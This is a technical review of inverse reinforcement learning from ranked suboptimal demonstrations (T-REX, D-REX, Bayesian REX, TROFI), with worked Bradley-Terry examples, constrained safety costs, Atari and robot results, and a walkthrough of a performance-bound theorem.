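# Learning rewards and safety costs from ranked, suboptimal demonstrations

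## What a ranking of demonstrations says about a reward or a cost

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recorded attempts at a task instead of from a hand-written objective. Most methods assume that the attempts are good. A smaller group of methods starts from poor attempts that a person or an automatic procedure has ranked from worst to best. The program infers a numerical objective that accounts for the ranking, then searches for behaviour that scores higher on it than any of the attempts.

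A program can also learn what to avoid from comparisons. If people can tell which of two attempts was more dangerous, the program can fit a number that measures danger, then pursue its task while keeping that number low. This requires more informative data than learning an objective, because a safety rule needs a boundary between allowed and forbidden behaviour, while an objective only needs to favour better behaviour. Demonstrations often don't reach that boundary, since few people will do something dangerous, such as driving off the road, just to demonstrate it. The central question about these methods is whether anyone can trust a learned boundary in a region that no demonstration entered.

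### Demonstrations, policies and returns

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints or the picture on a game screen. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states, sometimes with the actions included, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. Researchers often discount the sum, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ below 1, so that early rewards count for more. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of someone or something attempting the task.

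Suppose a simulated legged robot's true reward at each step equals its forward speed, and the learner has no access to this reward. The learner has three demonstrations of equal length: a shuffle at 0.2 metres per second, a slow walk at 0.5 and a brisker walk at 0.8.

The most direct way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which treats each recorded state-action pair as a training example and fits a policy that maximises the probability of the recorded actions. If the demonstrator only shuffles and walks, a faithful clone will do the same, and nothing in the procedure pushes it to run. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, expect a clone to do about as well as the average demonstration, or at best slightly better if the demonstrator's mistakes are roughly uniformly random.

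Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the demonstrator's objective. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of return) can then look for a policy that does well under that reward. The assumption of optimality causes trouble when the demonstrations are poor. An algorithm that looks for a reward under which the brisk walk is the best possible behaviour can settle on one that peaks at 0.8 metres per second, and running then counts as a mistake. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's under the expert's own unknown reward, even if the algorithm never recovers that reward. This guarantee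 is useful when the expert is skilled, but of little use when the data are a shuffle and two walks. Later variants based on maximum entropy tolerate an occasional bad demonstration. But Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, which introduced the ranking method T-REX, object that these variants still look for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, which ties the result to the demonstrator's level.

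Unranked demonstrations also fit many different rewards. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including all three of the robot's. The T-REX paper notes that a single pair of unequally ranked demonstrations rules this reward out. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even a learner that knows the full optimal policy cannot distinguish between reward functions with the same optimal actions. They also show that if the learner sees only trajectories from that policy, the reward can take almost any value in states the policy never visits, as long as leaving the visited states would not increase the return.

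### Two ways to outperform the demonstrator

The D-REX paper by Brown, Goo and Niekum defines two senses in which a learner can beat the demonstrator. In the weaker sense, the policy's expected return under the true reward exceeds the average return of the demonstrations, and in the stronger sense it exceeds the return of the best demonstration. For the legged robot, these thresholds are 0.5 and 0.8 metres per second.

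In that paper's experiment with the video game Pong, the demonstrations averaged 3.7 points and the best scored 14.0. The clone scored 8.6, between the two. Across the paper's nine tasks, the clone scored below the average demonstration in six and above it in three, and it beat the best demonstration only in the game Q\*bert (1,013.75 points against 850). The clone's scores are the best of three random seeds, so if anything they overstate its performance.

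A policy exactly as skilled as the demonstrator has roughly an even chance of exceeding the average of a few recorded demonstrations through luck alone. The best demonstration is harder to beat, and it gets harder as the number of demonstrations grows, because a larger collection is more likely to contain an exceptionally good one.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To learn from a ranking, an algorithm needs a rule that connects scores with preferences. T-REX and many related methods take theirs from a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let R(A) and R(B) be the returns that a candidate reward function assigns to trajectories A and B. The model gives the probability that a labeller prefers A as

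P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = σ(R(A) − R(B)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. Only the difference between the two returns matters.

Suppose a candidate reward function assigns rewards of 1, 0 and 2 to the three steps of trajectory A, and 0, 1 and 1 to the three steps of trajectory B. The returns are 3 and 2, so the model predicts that the labeller will choose A with probability σ(3 − 2) ≈ 0.731. Training adjusts the reward function to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. The loss is about 0.31 if the labeller chose A and about 1.31 if the labeller chose B. An all-zero reward function gives each choice a probability of 0.5, so its loss is about 0.69 on every pair. Any reward function that orders every pair correctly has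 a lower loss.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the formula into deep reinforcement learning. Labellers watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one, and the reward network was trained to predict their picks. The paper compares the network's scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings likewise estimates the probability that one defeats the other. Labellers kept providing new comparisons while the policy trained. A ranking of demonstrations instead supplies all the comparisons in advance, so fitting the reward is a classification problem that requires no interaction with the environment.

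### A safety cost and its budget

Some requirements fit badly into a single reward. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the example of an industrial arm that learns by trial and error to assemble a new product, and that could damage itself, the plant or the people working nearby. The standard formulation, which they credit to Altman (1999), is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds to the reward a second number per step, the safety cost, and a budget d. Write J_R(π) for the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total safety cost. The problem is then to

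maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A task may have several such costs, each with its own budget, and a policy is feasible only if it stays within every budget.

The budget d limits the average cost, so with d = 5, a policy that incurs no cost on nine runs and a cost of 50 on the tenth is feasible. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model under a learned cost of harmfulness. They first formulated a stricter constraint that required every response to stay within the limit, but replaced it with a limit on the expected cost because reinforcement learning does not easily handle a guarantee over all possible responses.

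When nobody can write the cost function down, comparisons can supply it. A labeller who judges safety prefers the trajectory with the lower cost, so the formula needs only a change of sign. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, write it as

P(A ≻ B) = σ(C(B) − C(A)),

with C for the total safety cost of a trajectory. If the totals 3 and 2 in the example above were costs, the labeller would now choose B with probability 0.731. Dai and colleagues reach the same fit by turning the label round: they leave the formula alone and record the more harmful response as the winner.

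### What comparisons leave free

Adding 5 to the reward at every step of A and of B raises the returns to 18 and 17, but the difference is still 1 and the predicted probability is still 0.731. A constant k adds kT to the return of any trajectory with T steps, so it cancels whenever both trajectories have the same length. Discounting changes the amount added, but the amount is still the same for both. Because the data left the "position of the rewards" underdetermined, Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned rewards to a mean of zero. In a task of fixed length, adding a constant to the reward does not change which policy is best, because every policy gains the same amount. Adding a constant to a safety cost can change which policies stay within a fixed budget, because the budget does not shift with it.

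Adding 5 to the reward for every step leaves the predicted preference unchanged only if both trajectories have the same length. If B had taken five steps to collect its return of 2, the addition would have raised A's return by 15 and B's by 25, and the probability of preferring A would have fallen from 0.731 to about 0.0001. Skalse and colleagues show that an unlimited number of comparisons would determine the reward of every transition that can occur, provided that the labeller's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the comparisons cover all possible trajectory fragments, including single steps and empty fragments. Comparisons of whole trajectories from the starting state determine less, because they are unaffected by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for some function Φ with the same value at every starting state. Along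 a trajectory, the added terms cancel until only the starting value remains, and this value is the same for both trajectories, so reward can shift from one step to another without changing any predicted preference.

For a cost, labelling each response as safe or unsafe can remove the free constant. Dai and colleagues also collected these labels, and treated each one as a comparison with an imaginary response that sits exactly on the boundary and has cost zero. The probability that a response with cost C is unsafe is then σ(C), so adding a constant to every cost changes the predicted probability. Such labels, called anchor labels, don't fix the scale, because doubling every cost leaves each one on the same side of zero.

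A ranking alone holds less information than the formula suggests, because any increasing transformation of the trajectories' scores preserves it. For example, returns of 3 and 2 give the same order as returns of 300 and 2. *ResponseRank* states the classical condition for Bradley-Terry scores on a fixed set of items to have a definite solution up to an additive constant. The comparisons must form a strongly connected graph, so that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other.

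A strict ranking cannot meet the condition *ResponseRank* (2025) sets out, because no chain of wins leads from the worst demonstration back to the best. This affects training. Multiplying every reward in the example by 10 raises the predicted probability of the correct choice from 0.731 to 0.99995, so the loss falls although the order is unchanged. The final gaps between scores then depend on the limits the designer puts on the network and on when training stops.

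Any increasing transformation of whole-trajectory scores preserves their ranking, but an increasing transformation of per-step rewards may not. For example, if one trajectory earns rewards of 3 and 0 and another earns 2 and 2, the second has the higher total, 4 to 3. Squaring preserves the order of the individual rewards, but it changes the totals to 9 for the first trajectory and 8 for the second, which reverses the ranking.

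A labeller who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. If many people compare A with B and 73.1% choose A, the formula implies a gap of 1, whereas unanimous choices show only which is better. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general and warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. For instance, Christiano and colleagues assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, and under that assumption the same 73.1% implies a gap of about 1.13. If a demonstrator ranks each attempt only once, there are no frequencies from which to estimate a gap.

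A ranking omits the gaps between returns, which matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three trajectories rank low, middle and high. One policy always produces the middle trajectory, and another produces the low or the high one with equal probability. If the returns are 0, 5 and 6, the first policy has the higher expected return, 5 compared with 3. If they are 0, 1 and 10, the ranking is the same but the second policy has the higher expected return, 5 compared with 1. If the numbers are safety costs instead, which set is correct can determine which policy stays within its budget.

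A ranking also constrains only sums of reward over steps that appear in the ranked trajectories, and none of the legged robot's demonstrations contains a run. A reward that grows with speed and a reward that peaks at 0.8 metres per second both put the shuffle, the slow walk and the brisk walk in the right order, but only the first would lead a learner to run. Which one a learner finds depends on the features or network used to represent the reward, and on how varied the ranked demonstrations are.

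## Ranked demonstrations in simulated robots and Atari games (T-REX)

Only experiments can show whether a network trained on ranked demonstrations tends to find a reward that favours better behaviour than the demonstrations show. In 2019 Brown and colleagues tested this with T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) on three simulated robots and eight Atari games.

### From ranked trajectories to a policy

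T-REX starts with a list of trajectories ranked from worst to best. It fits a reward function to this ranking, then trains a policy on that reward by reinforcement learning. The reward function is a neural network with weights θ that takes a single state s and returns a reward r_θ(s). In Atari, the state is a stack of four screen images. Because the reward doesn't depend on actions, a demonstration can be a video with no record of which buttons the player pressed.

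Twelve ranked trajectories form only 66 pairs, which is very little training data for a network. T-REX therefore repeatedly draws two trajectories at random, takes a clip of the same length from each, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked trajectory as better. The robot experiments used 5,000 such pairs with clips of 50 steps, and most of the Atari experiments used 6,000 pairs with clips of 50 to 100 observations. Some labels are wrong. If the legged robot briefly stumbles during its brisk walk, a clip of the stumble can be labeled better than a clip of steady slow walking. Brown and colleagues accept these errors to get a larger training set.

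The rewards along a clip add up to its predicted return, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts two predicted returns into a probability. Training minimises

L(θ) = − Σ log [ exp R_θ(B) / (exp R_θ(A) + exp R_θ(B)) ],

where R_θ is the sum of r_θ(s) over the states of a clip, and the outer sum runs over all sampled pairs in which B comes from the higher-ranked trajectory.

Suppose the network gives the better clip a return of 3 and the worse clip a return of 2, so it assigns a probability of 0.731 to the correct order. A training step then raises the reward of every state in the better clip and lowers that of every state in the worse clip, each with a weight of 1 − 0.731 = 0.269. A pair that is already in the right order by a wide margin has almost no effect. If a state appears equally often in better and worse clips, the increases and decreases roughly cancel. The network therefore learns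 to give higher reward to whatever distinguishes the better trajectories, which may be forward speed or something that merely accompanies it.

For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues required the clip from the better trajectory to start no earlier than the clip from the worse one. Otherwise, the late stages of a poor game could be ranked below the opening of a good game, despite showing more progress. The rule also encourages rewards that rise as a game goes on. In Enduro, a racing game, a policy trained on rewards from short clips scored no points, so they trained the reward network on pairs of whole trajectories instead, keeping only every third to sixth frame.

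The second stage uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For the robots, the reward is the average output of five separately trained networks, plus the simulator's usual penalty for large joint torques. A policy trained on the penalty alone did not move forward, so the forward movement must come from the learned reward. For Atari, the network's output passes through a logistic function, which keeps the reward for each step between 0 and 1.

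### Robots that outran their demonstrations

The demonstrations came from PPO agents still training on the true reward. Brown and colleagues saved each robot's policy every 5 training steps for 500 steps, recorded one 1,000-step trajectory from each saved policy, and ranked the trajectories by true return. Because this ranking used the true return and no human judgement, the main experiments test T-REX with perfectly ranked demonstrations. To control how poor the demonstrations were, they grouped only the worst trajectories into overlapping sets, called stages. The stages held the worst 9, 12 and 24 trajectories for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; the worst 9, 12 and 18 for Hopper, a one-legged jumper; and the worst 12 and 40 for the four-legged Ant.

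The table shows the distance travelled. The last column comes from a later experiment in which the order of recording replaced the true ranking.

| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, ranked by training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 51.39 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 54.90 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 154.67 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 10.66 |
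| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 11.41 |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 11.17 |
| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 5.55 |
| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 1.28 |

In the first Hopper stage, T-REX learned from nine demonstrations that travelled at most 3.70 and produced a policy that travelled 15.13, nearly as far as the 15.94 reached by a policy trained on the true reward. The improvement on HalfCheetah was more limited. The robot crawls in the worst demonstrations, and the T-REX policy also crawled, but faster. It travelled 46.90, compared with 199.11 for a policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward extended the demonstrations' trend towards greater speed but did not lead to the upright gait that appears in later stages.

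Ant's second-stage policy clearly failed, covering 7.34 although one of the 40 demonstrations had covered 54.64. To see how well each learned reward extrapolated, Brown and colleagues tested it on trajectories outside the demonstrations, some of them much better than any demonstration. Predicted and true returns were strongly correlated for HalfCheetah and Hopper but less so for Ant.

### Scores in eight Atari games

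Each game had 12 demonstrations, again from partly trained PPO agents and ranked by true score. Brown and colleagues masked the score, the number of lives and other displays that would have revealed the ranking, such as the car's race position in Enduro. They trained policies for 50 million frames with three random seeds, averaged the scores from 30 games for each seed, and reported the best of the three averages. This favours T-REX somewhat, because a user without access to the true score could not identify the best seed.

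| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of crowd ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686.0 | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 63.0% | 3,457.2 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221.3 | 88.1% | 253.2 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 586.8 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2.0 | 79.6% | −13.0 |
| Q\*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,345.8 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
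| Seaquest | 373.3 | 600 | 747.3 | 80.4% | 655.3 |
| Space Invaders | 332.9 | 600 | 1,032.5 | 84.7% | 1,005.3 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. Two imitation methods did far worse. A form of behavioural cloning that works without recorded actions fell below the average demonstration in every game. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a classifier can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. GAIL beat the average demonstration only in Space Invaders, although all ten of its demonstrations came from the best demonstrator.

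In Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, predicted returns also tracked true returns well beyond the range of the demonstrations. In Space Invaders, the image with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed and the protective barriers intact, though no demonstration had cleared the screen. The network had evidently learned to predict higher reward when fewer aliens were left.

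*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) reports results for these five games from the same 12 demonstrations. Its method, Bayesian REX, draws many reward functions that fit the ranking instead of learning just one. Policies trained on the average of these functions beat the best demonstration in all five games, which supports the T-REX result. But scores depended heavily on the choice of reward function. In Enduro, training on the average reward gave a score of 487.7, compared with 135.0 for the single most probable reward and 586.8 for T-REX.

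T-REX also needed far fewer comparisons than an earlier method by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), at most 66 instead of the 3,400 that method collected during training. The earlier method started with four to seven demonstrations, which were on average 38 times better than T-REX's. T-REX scored higher in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, but lower in Beam Rider, Enduro, Hero and Pong.

### Pong, Q\*bert and Hero

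Pong counts as one of the seven successes, but the T-REX policy still lost on average. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward had overfitted to the demonstrations and favoured long games with no decisive winner. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so losing players who score more points tend to play longer games. This error is easy to learn from demonstrations by losing players because length is a good guide to their rank.

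The training procedure may have made this worse. The two clips in a Pong comparison have equal length, so the comparisons cannot determine whether an extra step of play should raise or lower the total reward. The logistic function makes every step's reward positive, so prolonging the game always increases the return.

Bayesian REX offers direct evidence that a learned reward can overvalue a policy whose games run long. In Beam Rider, the average predicted returns of four partly trained agents rose with their true scores, up to 57.6 for the best agent. A policy that did nothing had an average predicted return of 102.5, even though it scored no points. Its game ran for 99,994 steps, until the emulator timed out. Predictions for this policy varied widely across the sampled reward functions, and the 5th percentile was −1,557.1, compared with 31.5 for the best agent. A designer could therefore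 have avoided choosing the idle policy by comparing 5th percentiles instead of averages.

Disagreement between reward functions is a warning sign, but it can also make a good policy look risky. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out layers of bricks, a Bayesian REX policy scored 401.0, while the best demonstration scored only 32. Yet the policy's 5th percentile was −370.2, far below the 1.0 of a policy that never released the ball. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* attributes this to the demonstrations, which never reached the top layers of bricks and so could not rule out a reward for hitting only the lower ones. Adding one recorded game from each policy supplied the missing evidence, with the high scorer's game ranked above all the demonstrations and the idle policy's ranked below them. The high scorer's 5th percentile then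 rose to 289.1, and the idle policy's fell to −13.5.

The score of 32,345.8 in Q\*bert is also weak evidence that the learned reward was accurate. The policy beat the demonstrator even though predicted and true returns correlated poorly in this game. Brown and colleagues found that the policy scored by repeatedly luring an enemy, Coily, off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. In their later paper on D-REX, they describe a known loophole in Q\*bert that yields nearly unlimited points, and they exclude the game when calculating average improvement.

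T-REX failed on Hero, scoring 0 when the best demonstration scored 13,235. In this game, the player moves through a maze, blows up walls, rescues people and destroys enemies. Brown and colleagues attribute the failure to poor extrapolation and the game's complexity. They saw the same pattern with recordings of novice human players, ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best human recording in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, where it scored 20,000.2 against 4,210. It scored 0 against 2,600 in Montezuma's Revenge and 550.7 against 1,360 in Ms Pacman. Both games, like Hero, require the player to navigate a maze while balancing several aims.

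Adding demonstrations does not always fix a poor reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study demonstrators who each come with a stated limit on how far they fall short of the optimum. Their method keeps every reward function that is consistent with all the limits. They construct data sets for which their bound on this method's error is arbitrarily small, but any reward fitted with a T-REX-style ranking loss still scores the truly optimal behaviour below some alternative by at least a fixed amount. The proof shows that such data sets exist but does not show that they are common. They also point out that when two demonstrators are equally good but specialise in different tasks, a ranking method has no difference in rank to learn from.

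### Errors in the ranking

To measure the effect of ranking errors, Brown and colleagues randomly swapped neighbours in the ranking of the nine demonstrations from the first Hopper stage. Performance declined gradually as errors increased, and T-REX tolerated up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order, or roughly 5 of the 36. These are mild errors, though, because swapping neighbours mostly misorders demonstrations of similar quality.

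In a harder test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched the Atari demonstrations in pairs, with a short description of the game's goal, and chose the better one or answered "Not Sure". Each pair received six labels, and Brown and colleagues used the most common one. After they dropped ties and undecided pairs, 54 to 59 labelled pairs remained per game. They report that these labels were 63% to 88% accurate, although their own figure for Enduro is 58.6%. They expected the labels to be a worst case, because the workers had not played the games and some may have clicked at random.

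T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Label accuracy was a poor predictor of success. T-REX did well in Beam Rider with 63.0% correct labels, while its score in Pong fell to −13.0 with 79.6% correct. In Enduro, where the labels were little better than chance, the score dropped from 586.8 to 0.03. Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but reversing the best and worst demonstrations may do more harm than reversing two similar ones. In four games the crowd ranking led to a higher score than the true ranking did, which suggests that chance in policy training explains much of the smaller differences.

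If the demonstrator is learning, later attempts are usually better than earlier ones, so the order of recording can also serve as a rough ranking, without any labels. Brown and colleagues tried this with the robots, and the results in the first table are close to those from the true ranking in most stages. They report that these policies beat both imitation methods everywhere except in Ant's second stage, but their figures also show GAIL ahead in Hopper's third stage, where it travelled 12.63 and time-ranked T-REX 11.17. The approach needs a demonstrator who is improving, and in this experiment it was an agent trained on the true reward.

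### TROFI and learning from a fixed data set

After T-REX learns a reward function, the policy still has to train in the environment, for 50 million frames in Atari. That much trial and error could be slow or dangerous for a physical robot. Offline reinforcement learning avoids it by training the policy only on recorded behaviour, but the usual algorithms need a reward for every recorded step, and these rewards are often missing. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) uses T-REX to supply them. Its motivating case is a game studio that has large archives of human play but no numerical definition of good play.

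TROFI ranks a subset of the recorded trajectories, fits a T-REX reward to that subset, and uses it to label every step in the archive. An offline algorithm called TD3+BC then trains the policy. It maintains an estimate Q(s, a) of the future return after taking action a in state s, and chooses the policy π that maximises the average over the data of

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)².

The first term rewards actions with high estimated returns. The second, a behavioural cloning term, penalises departures from the recorded action a. The factor λ rescales Q so that neither term dominates. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) analyses a different offline algorithm that divides the work in the same way. With pairwise preferences instead of numerical trajectory scores, only the reward-fitting step changes, from squared regression to logistic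 regression.

Sestini and colleagues tested TROFI on 12 data sets from D4RL, a public collection of simulated robot data. The recordings range from mediocre to expert, and scores are normalised so that an expert scores about 100. TROFI averaged 84.8, compared with 82.7 for TD3+BC with the true reward and 48.6 for behavioural cloning. The average fell to 36.3 when a constant replaced every reward, and to 25.0 with random rewards. As in the main T-REX experiments, the ranking came from true returns, not from people. On one data set, moving 20% of the ranked trajectories to wrong positions lowered the score only from 92.5 to 90.0.

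TROFI's small lead over the true reward depends on tuning. Sestini and colleagues tried ranking 100%, 50%, 10% and 5% of the trajectories, and their main results use whichever share worked best on each data set. Using the same share for every data set gives averages of 80.0, 82.3, 80.9 and 80.3, respectively, all slightly below the true reward's 82.7. TROFI still needs few ranked trajectories, since 5% of a Hopper data set can be just ten.

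A learned reward can beat the true one on a particular data set because it is easier for the algorithm to use. On the mediocre HalfCheetah data, TROFI scored 55.1, while training on the true reward scored 48.2. The Q estimates correlated with the actual discounted returns at 0.56 under the learned reward and 0.14 under the true reward. Simple linear changes to the true reward, such as multiplying it by a constant, also improved the score. Because these changes should leave the best policy the same, the gain came from easier estimation.

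Good offline scores are weak evidence that a reward is good unless the experiment also tests deliberately bad rewards. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced the rewards in D4RL data with zeros or with their average and found that many scores barely changed. On mediocre Hopper data, one algorithm scored 1,152.1 with the true rewards and 1,192.8 with the average. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that another algorithm could learn good Hopper policies even when the sign of the true reward was reversed. Offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour, so they can do well on good recordings even with a bad reward. TROFI's comparisons with constant and random rewards show that the learned reward mattered on most of its robot data. They are much weaker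 evidence for its 3D video game, where TROFI scored 34.5, the true reward 34.4, cloning 33.8 and a constant reward 33.1.

On Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robotic hand, TROFI scored a total of 128.4 over 12 data sets, while cloning scored 706.6. Using the true reward instead of the learned one gave 124.0, so TROFI's low score was mainly due to TD3+BC rather than the learned reward.

Staying close to the recordings limits how far a policy can exploit errors in the learned reward, but also how far it can go beyond the recorded behaviour. The policy can still produce new behaviour by combining pieces of different trajectories. Shin, Dragan and Brown recorded a simulated point-like robot travelling between random locations, then asked a person to compare clips from the recordings. The policy learned to circle anticlockwise, which the robot never did in the recordings.

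## Rankings made by adding noise to a copied policy (D-REX)

T-REX and TROFI both need a ranking, and in most of their experiments it came from true returns that a real user would not have. People can rank demonstrations instead, but the work is tedious, they make mistakes, and they may see no difference between attempts of similar quality. Older recordings often have no ranking. D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which Brown and colleagues also introduced in 2019, needs no labels from people. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, replaces a growing share of the policy's actions with random ones, and ranks the resulting attempts by the amount of noise, with less noise ranking higher.

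### From a copied policy to a ranking

D-REX first trains a clone of the demonstrator by behavioural cloning on the unranked demonstrations. The designer then picks a noise schedule, a list of noise levels between 0 and 1. At noise level η, the agent takes the clone's action with probability 1 − η and a uniformly random action with probability η. D-REX records several runs at each level and labels each run as better than any run with more noise. It does not compare runs at the same level. It then fits a reward function to the labels using T-REX's ranking loss and trains a new policy on that reward with reinforcement learning.

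Suppose a clone of the legged robot walks at 0.5 metres per second, and random actions slow it down and make it wobble. A reward that increases with speed fits the resulting ranking. Floor colour is the same at every noise level, so it cannot help explain the ranking. Reinforcement learning can then use the speed reward to look for speeds above 0.5 metres per second, although no noisy run reached them. But a reward for smooth movement alone would also fit the ranking, and the robot could earn a high reward by standing still.

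Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and on seven Atari games. For each robot, they cloned a single trajectory of 1,000 steps, then recorded five runs at each of 20 evenly spaced noise levels, from 0 up to but not including 1. They discarded pairs of runs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which made training more stable. For each game, they cloned ten demonstrations and recorded 20 runs at each of five noise levels (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.02). Both schedules produce 100 ranked runs. D-REX needs the demonstrator's recorded actions to train the clone, whereas T-REX can learn from video alone.

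The Atari noise schedule stops at 0.02 because a clone with no randomness can get stuck. In Breakout, for example, it may lose the ball and never release another. Brown and colleagues also added four 500-step recordings in which the player did nothing, and ranked them last. Without them, the learned reward often gave a small bonus for staying alive, and the agent sometimes stayed at the start screen to collect it. These recordings add some human knowledge to a method that otherwise ranks automatically. Ranking inaction last suits a game, but it could be badly wrong for a safety cost. Brown and colleagues note that inaction may be the best choice in extremely risky situations.

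### What the noise has to do

D-REX assumes that the clone performs better than a random policy and that adding noise makes it perform worse. Brown and colleagues support this with a simplified calculation. Each state has one optimal action out of |A| possible actions, and the clone chooses it with a constant probability β. At noise level η, the probability of a suboptimal action is then

p(η) = (1 − β)(1 − η) + η(|A| − 1)/|A|.

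With four actions and β = 0.6, this probability rises from 0.4 with no noise to 0.575 at η = 0.5 and 0.75 at η = 1. It rises only if β is greater than 1/|A|, so the clone must choose the optimal action more often than chance. If β were 0.2, noise would reduce the probability of a mistake from 0.8 to 0.75, and the ranking would be reversed.

More mistakes need not mean a lower return, since one step off a ledge can reduce it more than a hundred clumsy steps on flat ground. Brown and colleagues write that they prove returns fall with noise, with high probability, but in their appendix they prove only that the number of suboptimal actions rises. They also give an upper bound on the loss of return that grows with noise, but this does not show that the loss itself grows. The stuck clone in Breakout is a counterexample from their own experiments, because a little noise helps it continue playing.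 The case for the second assumption is therefore mainly empirical. In the robots and games they tested, average returns declined nearly steadily as noise increased.

### A condition for beating the demonstrator

The D-REX paper also includes a theorem (Theorem 1) about when a learned reward leads to better performance than the demonstrations. The theorem applies to any method that learns a reward and does not involve rankings or noise.

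The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, R̂(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of numbers that describe state s and w is a list of weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The features may be simple measurements or the outputs of a neural network's last hidden layer. The true reward is R\*(s) = R̂(s) + ε(s), where ε(s) is the error in state s, and ‖ε‖∞ is the largest absolute error in any state.

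Each policy π has expected feature counts Φ_π, the discounted totals of each feature that it accumulates. Let π\* be the optimal policy under the true reward and π̂ the learned policy. The feature-count error ε_Φ is the largest difference between their counts on any single feature. Write J(π) for the true expected return of a policy and J(D) for the average true return of the demonstrations. Theorem 1 guarantees that J(π̂) > J(D) if

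J(π\*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ).

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, the amount by which the average demonstration falls below the optimal policy. To prove the theorem, write the learned policy's own shortfall as

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = w·(Φ_π\* − Φ_π̂) + E_π\*[Σ γ^t ε(s_t)] − E_π̂[Σ γ^t ε(s_t)].

The first term on the right is at most the sum of the absolute weights times the largest difference in feature counts, so it cannot exceed ε_Φ. The discount factors 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). Each of the two expectations therefore lies between −‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ) and ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ), and they differ by at most 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ). The learned policy's shortfall is thus no larger than the right side of the condition. If the demonstrator's shortfall is larger than that, the learned policy has the higher return. (The last line of the published proof has a minus sign in front of the second error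 term, but the derivation gives a plus.)

Suppose the legged robot's optimal policy runs at a steady 3 metres per second and γ = 0.99, so that 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The optimal return is then 300. The three demonstrations average 0.5 metres per second. If they continued at that average speed indefinitely, their average return would be 50, so the demonstrator's shortfall would be 250.

Now suppose the learned reward has a single feature, an estimate of speed, with a weight of 1, and the estimate is wrong by at most 0.5 metres per second in any state. The reward-error term is 2 × 0.5 × 100 = 100. Suppose also that the optimal policy's estimated speed is on average 1 metre per second above the learned policy's, so ε_Φ is also 100. The two errors add up to 200, which is less than 250, so the guarantee holds. The learned policy's return is at least 300 − 200 = 100, or an average of 1 metre per second.

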